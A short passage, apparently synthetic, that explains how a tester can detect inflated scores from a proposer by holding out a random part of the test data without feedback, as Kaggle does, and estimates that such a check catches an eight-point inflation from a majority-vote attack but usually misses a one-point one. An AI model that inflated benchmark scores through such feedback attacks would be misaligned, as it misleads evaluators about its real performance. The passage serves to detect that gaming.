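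A tester can check a particular proposer by copying Kaggle's design, which means setting aside a random part of the test data, giving no feedback from it, and comparing the scores on the two parts when the run ends. With 1,521 records in each part, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points for a candidate scoring near 0.50. The check would therefore easily detect the eight-point inflation from the majority-vote attack but would usually miss a one-point inflation.
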